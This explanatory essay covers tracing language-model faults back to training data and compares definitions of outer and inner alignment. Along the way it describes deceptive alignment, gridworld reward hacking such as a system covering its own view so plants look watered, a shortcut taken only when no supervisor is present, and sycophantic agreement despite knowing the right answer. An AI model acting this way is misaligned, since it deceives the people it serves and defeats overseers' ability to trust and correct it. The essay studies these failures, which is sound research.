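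After finding training examples that seem relevant to a behaviour, researchers still have to test whether those examples caused it. To do this, they have to change the examples, retrain the model and compare it with a model retrained after the same change to randomly chosen examples.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested influence scores for training examples on models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad career advice. Models trained on all the advice gave harmful answers to about 45% of test questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this, while removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40% and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The researchers retrained twelve times for each comparison. The scores were therefore informative, although they worked best for the model that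 had produced them.

But examples with low influence could still be harmful. Training on a random 5% of the advice produced about as much harm as training on all of it. Each example may therefore help to cause the behaviour even if removing it changes nothing, because the remaining examples have the same effect.

Redundancy may also help to explain a less favourable result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the training examples that most affected whether four open models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples, either to decline or to answer anyway, changed the models' behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. This shows that influence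 scores can identify good places to intervene, but not that the original answers caused the behaviour, because rewriting teaches the model something new.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven broader habits in OLMo 3, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that various methods identified as responsible for a habit, and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing random examples, except for refusals. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling".

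The methods could find bad data. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of bad advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
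| Similarity of internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

A more likely explanation for the failure on broad habits is that the model had mostly acquired them earlier. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of them, though not refusals. Rosser and Lee suspect that almost any fine-tuning makes the model act as an assistant, and that the habits come with that role. They used a small fraction of OLMo's fine-tuning data and adjusted only a limited set of added parameters, so full training might give different results.

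Attribution worked better when a checkpoint comparison had already identified the training stage responsible. The interpretability company Goodfire found that OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests before DPO but complied with many of them afterwards if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then searched the 378,000 preference pairs for those whose two answers differed in a similar way. In the pairs that matched best, the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

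Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. The most effective repair filtered the data by source model instead of by individual pair. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four most problematic reduced harmful answers by 84%.

Some faults come from a pattern across many individually correct examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the open model Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and answers that correctly rejected them. The model had learned to reject questions in that format. Removing those examples reduced the error, and so did adding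 questions in the same format about true inventions. The second repair would be hard to find by looking only for harmful examples, because it supplied examples the data lacked.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* raises the related objection that attribution will always rank some example as the most influential, even if the ranking does not explain the behaviour. After DPO, for example, OLMo 3 7B Instruct had learned to validate a user's psychosis. The preference pair with the highest influence score favoured complying over refusing, and the pair with the lowest score favoured refusing, but the scores do not explain why the model learned to comply. The researchers instead tried to predict changes in a model's values from the average direction of the whole dataset. Their predictions were generally better than chance, but they call the results somewhat inconclusive.

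### What each method requires, and who can use it

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish about cause | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing logged answers and rewards, as OpenAI did | Usage records, answers from training, reward scores | Where a habit is concentrated and which reward favours it | Usually only the developer |
| Comparing checkpoints | Saved copies from each stage and a test for the behaviour | The stage at which the measured behaviour changed | Anyone, if the developer publishes the checkpoints |
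| Auditing preference data | The data and access to a model's internal activity | What training is likely to reinforce; training runs must confirm it | Anyone with open data and a suitable open model |
| Attributing behaviour to examples | The training data and, for most methods, the model's parameters | Likely sources; retraining must show a larger effect than changing random examples | Anyone with open data, an open model and enough computing power |

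Cost limits what outsiders can trace, even when everything is public. Nguyen's test needs only 400 short prompts per checkpoint. Once Goodfire had built its measure of compliance, scoring all the preference pairs cost about $30, while a gradient-based method cost $320 and having a language model read each pair cost $500. These prices don't include retraining, which is needed for evidence that a suspected cause produced the behaviour.

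Outsiders can search closed models for strange behaviour but can rarely trace its origin. Murray and colleagues built a tool in which a language model writes prompts with various combinations of features. The tool scores the replies for a chosen fault, then concentrates on the features that produced it. It needs only ordinary access to the model under test. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers could trace similar denials in Tülu 3 to particular examples because its training data are public, but they could only guess at the cause in Claude. ChatGPT's users likewise noticed the goblins, but only OpenAI had the reward scores that linked them to the Nerdy personality.

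## Are these gaps failures of outer alignment?

AI safety researchers often divide faults into failures of *outer alignment*, where the training objective was wrong, and failures of *inner alignment*, where the objective was right but the model failed to take it on. This division is coarser than tracing a fault to one stage of training, which shows developers where to try a repair. Researchers disagree about where many specification gaps belong, mostly because they disagree about what counts as part of the objective.

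Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the terms for learned models that are also optimisers, which they define as systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for parameters with a low loss, and the model it produces may be one too. They call the training objective the *base objective* and the learned model's own objective the *mesa-objective*. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

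Their example is a system that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so a system that learns to reach red things earns the same reward. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, that system will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The reward was correct, so this is a failure of inner alignment.

Most of the systems discussed so far don't fit this scheme. Hubinger and colleagues point out that image classifiers generally do no optimising of their own, so on a strict reading a skin-cancer classifier cannot have an inner alignment problem. Many people now use "inner alignment" more loosely. MIT's *Week 3*, a course session outline, applies it to models that rely on shortcuts which matched the reward in training but not in deployment.

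### What belongs to the objective?

Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as "whatever criterion" training uses to choose between possible systems. For the hiring model, that criterion was

E[ J(f(x), y′) ], with (x, y′) coming from P̂

where y′ is an assessor's rating and P̂ is the mix of candidates in the records. But the same paper also describes outer alignment as matching the specified loss function to the intended goal, and the loss function is only J. A squared error does not favour men. The hiring model's objective was therefore sound if "objective" means J, and faulty if it includes the labels.

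A third reading also includes P̂, so a group's absence from the sample would be a fault in the objective. The paper's reinforcement learning example, expected return, fits this reading best, because a system's average return depends on the environment it acts in. Kenton and colleagues differ from Rudner and Toner in much the same way over how much the design specification includes.

Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) defines outer alignment more narrowly. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is *intent aligned*. This means roughly that humans would not object to the results if the model perfectly achieved the goal that its behaviour reveals. In a comment on John Wentworth's forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), Hubinger explained that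 infinite data include everything the model will encounter in deployment as well as in training. Under this definition, a group missing from the training data does not threaten outer alignment, because the infinite data would include it, but biased labels still do, because an infinite number of biased ratings would have the same bias.

Hubinger assigns the remaining failures to robustness. *Objective robustness* is whether the goal shown by a model's behaviour stays in line with the base objective. *Capability robustness* is whether the model still pursues that goal effectively in new situations. Inner alignment is the part of objective robustness that applies to models that are optimisers.

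Wentworth objected that the data distribution still matters even with infinite data. With endless medical scans, identical images would recur, some from patients with cancer and some from patients without it. Suppose a certain scan is ten times as common among people with cancer as among people without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, 71% of people with that scan have the disease. In a screening programme where 1% have it, the figure is 9%. A model that sees only the scan and learns from a mixture of both places can give the optimal estimate for the mixture, but that estimate would be wrong for both the clinic and the screening programme.

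Predictions about patients, borrowers and job candidates are nearly always uncertain in this way. Wentworth suggested asking instead whether models that are optimal on the deployment distribution are aligned. This removes the ambiguity, provided someone has specified that distribution.

### Can better data solve outer alignment?

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment research has concentrated on algorithms and loss functions and often underestimated the importance of data. *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 20 to 50 full-time equivalent researchers work on the problem. They hope that reducing noise and bias from annotators will make models more reliably aligned.

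A stronger version of this view equates outer alignment with data quality, at least for general-purpose methods such as reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The data are good enough if some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

This framing draws attention to ordinary mistakes, which could ruin even a method that was perfect in theory. It also helps to distinguish errors that may get worse as models improve from those that won't. A tired annotator may click the wrong button whichever model wrote the answer. But if annotators can't tell whether an answer is right, training rewards answers that look right, and a more capable model can produce more convincing ones.

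Critics reply that appealing to perfect labels assumes the problem is already solved. A large enough network could learn to reproduce unlimited correct judgements about everything that matters, but nobody knows how to obtain such judgements, so a real solution has to work with labels that people can provide. This objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Hospitals already had records of illness, so replacing cost with a better label removed most of the bias in the care-management tool. But the pneumonia team could not have learned from more careful labelling how asthmatic patients would have fared at home.

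The critics also object that data do not determine how a model generalises. Take an aligned policy π and a case x₀ that will occur in use but never occurs in training. Change the policy so that it does something harmful in case x₀ and is otherwise the same. The new policy, π′, is unaligned, but

average reward of π′ in training = average reward of π in training

So π does not score higher than every unaligned policy, and the condition for good data fails, as it does for any training distribution that omits even one case in which the system could do harm.

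Many supporters of the data-quality view respond by treating generalisation as a separate problem. Good data then specify only what the model should do in cases like those in training. If supporters insist instead that the data must cover every case, they again rely on data that nobody can collect.

### Does every failure in use count as outer?

Wentworth began with a broad definition of outer alignment, which requires every system that performs well in training to also perform well in deployment. If a trained system misbehaves in deployment but was optimal in training, the training objective gave its highest score to a system that misbehaves, which is an outer alignment failure. If the system was not optimal in training, the training algorithm failed to find the best system. Under this definition, inner alignment failures can therefore arise only from imperfect optimisation.

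Wentworth applies the argument to evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive success. Contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment where human desires evolved, so a willingness to use them did not reduce reproductive success there. He counts birth control as a failure of outer alignment because reproductive success in the old environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one.

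AI safety researchers care most about this classification in the case of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because it is being trained, then pursues a different goal after deployment. Wentworth's argument implies that this is an outer failure if optimisation is perfect, because the objective gave a deceptive model the highest possible score. Hubinger says it is never an outer failure, because with infinite data that include deployment, the model would have to misbehave on some of the data and lose reward for it.

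Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that training never matches deployment exactly, so Wentworth's definition would make almost every problem that first appears in deployment a failure of outer alignment. Even a problem that appeared in training, but too rarely for training to remove it, could count as a fault in the training distribution. Wentworth replied that outer alignment requires only a training procedure that is robust to the changes that matter, not identical environments.

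Wentworth later added an update saying that the dispute had come from different definitions, and restated the argument as

outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

The restatement is more useful to someone repairing a pipeline because it puts biased labels and missing groups under different terms. Under the original definition, both are outer failures, although fixing the first requires new labels and fixing the second requires new cases.

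### Specification or robustness?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers another way to sort faults, which doesn't depend on what the model is optimising. The paper presents eight kinds of small grid-based worlds for testing learning systems. Each world has a reward function R, which the system receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the system and measures what the designers want. The problem is one of *specification* if R and R* differ, and one of *robustness* if they are the same.

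A boat race illustrates a specification problem. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked square clockwise, but R* counts progress around the track. Two algorithms both learned to earn the points by moving back and forth over one square. A world with a lake of lava illustrates a robustness problem. R and R* agree, but the designers moved the bridge over the lava by one square after training, and some of the trained systems moved straight toward the lava. Reaching the goal added 50 points and each step subtracted 1. The two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed world.

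For a predictive system, the intended label Y corresponds to R* and the recorded label Y′ to R. The care-management tool had a specification problem because its recorded label, cost, differed from the intended one, need. A smile detector with accurate labels but too few women in its sample had a robustness problem. When developers split a model's error by re-sampling and relabelling, the relabelling term measures the specification problem and the re-sampling term measures the robustness problem.

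Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve higher priority than robustness problems because they do not correct themselves. A system usually earns more reward by becoming more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to fix the fault. This argument seems weaker for pipelines than for the gridworlds, because developers can retrain on cases the system got wrong only if those cases come back with correct labels, which refused loan applications never do.

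Selective labels also show that a small change in how data is recorded can turn a robustness problem into a specification problem. If a lender leaves refused applicants out of its training data, the remaining labels are correct and the problem is one of robustness. If it records all of them as defaulters, some labels are wrong and the problem is one of specification. In a similar case from the gridworlds, the system is penalised for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues class this as a specification problem because, when the supervisor is absent, R gives no penalty for a shortcut that R* counts as bad.

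In the gridworlds, the designers could write down the performance function R*. For real systems, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, it exists only implicitly in what the designer wants, so developers have to approximate it, for example by asking experts to relabel a sample.

### A test with a perfect optimiser

The definitions suggest testing whether a model would satisfy the requirement if training optimized the pipeline's objective perfectly. The objective here is exactly what the pipeline computes, including its loss, its recorded labels and the distribution its data represent. Several models may tie for best on that objective, so all, some or none of them may satisfy the requirement.

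The test has to use the distribution rather than the finite list of training examples. A reader of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* pointed out in the comments that a model can always get a perfect score on finite data by memorising the answers, and such a score is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

More accurate prediction would not remove any of the gap in the care-management tool. Even a perfect predictor of cost would rank Black patients below equally sick White patients, whose care costs more.

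If a group is missing from the sample, every model that gives the right answers for the rest of the population is optimal, whatever it does with the missing group. Some optimal models will therefore satisfy the requirement.

The standard RLHF objective, which penalises divergence from the starting model, has a single best policy. If biased preferences lead the reward model to give extra reward for agreeing with users, whether or not they are right, that policy endorses more of users' mistakes than the starting model did.

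Copies of an image classifier trained from different random seeds get similar scores on ordinary photographs but different scores on pixelated ones. If the training distribution contains no pixelated photographs, the objective does not distinguish between the copies, and only some of the models that are optimal under it satisfy the requirement.

The weighted loss for chest X-rays in *Misaligned by Design* is not a failure of outer alignment, despite the paper's title. The loss correctly expressed the developers' priorities, but training did not find the model that minimised it.

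| Gap | Optimal models that satisfy the requirement | Criterion of Leike and colleagues | Wentworth's original definition | Hubinger's 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recorded in place of need | None | Specification | Outer | Outer |
| Group missing from the sample | Some | Robustness | Outer | Not outer |
| Preferences biased towards agreement | None | Specification | Outer | Outer |
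| Copies that differ by random seed | Some | Robustness | Outer | Not outer |
| Correctly weighted loss that trains badly | All | Robustness | Imperfect optimisation | Not outer |

The definitions of outer alignment agree about objectives for which every optimal model is bad. They disagree about missing groups and random seeds, where a good model can be optimal under the objective but a bad one can be too.

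### Where the test gives no clear answer

The result for random seeds changes if pixelated photographs are rare in training rather than absent. Suppose they make up one image in 10,000, and one model gets 70% of them right while another gets 20%. The first model's overall accuracy is then 0.005 percentage points higher, which is two or three images in a test set of 50,000. A perfect optimiser would choose the first model, so the objective is not at fault by that standard, even though real training could easily return either model.

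The result can also depend on which functions the model can represent. In the earlier example with a 95/5 sample, the optimal model served both groups if it could give each its own answer, but failed group B if it had to give everyone the same one. The loss, labels and sample are identical in both cases, so whether the objective is at fault depends on whether the family of functions counts as part of it.

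RLHF has two stages of training, each with its own objective. If the reward model learns from raters' sensible choices that agreement is always good, it has generalised wrongly from correct data. The chatbot is then trained to maximise the reward model's scores, so for the chatbot the same mistake is part of the objective and counts as a failure of outer alignment.

Human raters create a further problem because nobody knows how they would have judged most of the answers a model could give. A chatbot might learn to win approval by persuading raters of something false, even though no such answer appeared in its training data. The fault is outer if the objective was to get the rater's click, however obtained, because the chatbot has optimised that objective well, but inner if the objective was to earn the rater's informed approval, because the chatbot has learned the wrong goal. The training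 data fit both objectives equally well. According to the comments on Hubinger's post, outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the reward function is not well defined.

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) classifies failures without relying on such hypothetical rewards. A model learns nothing more in a test environment, so the reward it would have received there cannot have caused its behaviour. Ngo therefore asks whether the main cause was incorrect rewards during training, which makes the failure outer, or the way the model generalised from them, which makes it inner. Developers can investigate this by changing one possible cause at a time and retraining. This will not always identify a single cause. In the forum-filter example, two of the 17 points of error arose only because the sample and the labels were both faulty.

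Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, suggests deciding in advance how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. People's expectations depend on the system. The goals of a very general AI system would be incomplete if they did not rule out kidnapping people to do better at answering questions. For a narrow question-answering program, having to mention kidnapping seems odd, and people expect the training process to prevent it.

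An objective that fails the test may still produce a good system. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that a loss function does not have to reflect what its designers want, because its role is to shape what the model learns. Bhalla and colleagues provide some support for this, since the activation steering they tested reduced unwanted habits that the preference data still favoured. The test is therefore better for finding objectives that need attention than for predicting the result of a particular training run.

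### When the model can read the requirement

The systems in the gridworlds received no explanation of their task. In one world, a system had to water tomatoes and was rewarded for each plant that looked watered. Both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the system's head, which made every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues asked how the system could have known that this was not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. A current language model given the task in words would have little difficulty telling the two apart.

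In cases like this, designers can easily convey what they intend, but a model can understand an instruction and still have learned to act against it. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy at the time its rewards made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Tang and colleagues found that models often gave in to a mistaken user while their written reasoning still contained the correct position. The perfect-optimiser test explains how this can happen. If agreeing with the user receives more reward than correcting them, the best policy is to agree, even when the model knows the right answer.

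Developers can try to build written instructions into the objective by having a language model judge answers against them. Training then optimises the judge's scores, which may not match what the writer of the instructions meant. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, instructions that emphasised supportiveness and empathy made a model slightly more sycophantic.

Understanding also doesn't let a model recover information that is missing from its instructions, as in the vague requests that Richter and Papadakis gave to coding models, or from its data, as in the pneumonia records.

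A model's understanding of a requirement may be most useful for checking the data before training. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, a language model that read each example found nearly all the bad financial advice. This method works for faults that a reader can recognise in a single example. It would not reveal that a group was missing, or that a collection contained only questions with false premises, unless someone also asked the model to check the whole collection.

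### When people disagree about the requirement

These definitions all compare an objective with an intention, but they differ on whose intention. Hubinger and colleagues refer to the programmers' goal, while Hubinger's later definition refers to humans in general and to actions that "we" would judge to be bad. Whether an objective counts as outer-aligned can depend on this choice. The pneumonia model's objective, for example, meets an insurer's requirement but not that of a doctor deciding on admissions.

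When raters disagree with one another, there may be no reward function that represents them, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority means a difference in reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would have to satisfy

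[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 3 × 0.69 = 2.08

but the left side is always zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. More data would only confirm that fit.

Even when a reward function fits the votes exactly, developers have to decide what to do for the minority. Suppose that 60% of people prefer gentle criticism of their writing and 40% prefer blunt criticism, and that the starting model gives each kind half the time. With β = 1, the exponential formula produces a model that is gentle 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, the model is gentle 98% of the time. Developers usually choose β to control how far training moves the model, but here it also determines how often the model gives the criticism the minority prefers. Neither result comes from an error in the data, and the objective cannot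 be called aligned or misaligned until someone decides how the system should treat people who want different things.

For matters of taste, such as the tone of criticism, the system can ask each user. Personalising answers is risky, though, because user profiles also increased inappropriate agreement in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that people share. If two patients need the same kidney and prefer different allocation rules, the hospital can't follow both, and a forum has to either keep or remove a comment.

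In those cases, someone with the authority has to choose a rule, and the people it affects may reasonably reject the choice. Developers can still apply the perfect-optimiser test to each group's requirement separately. The hospital or the forum would then learn whose requirement its current objective enforces. It may never have chosen that requirement deliberately.
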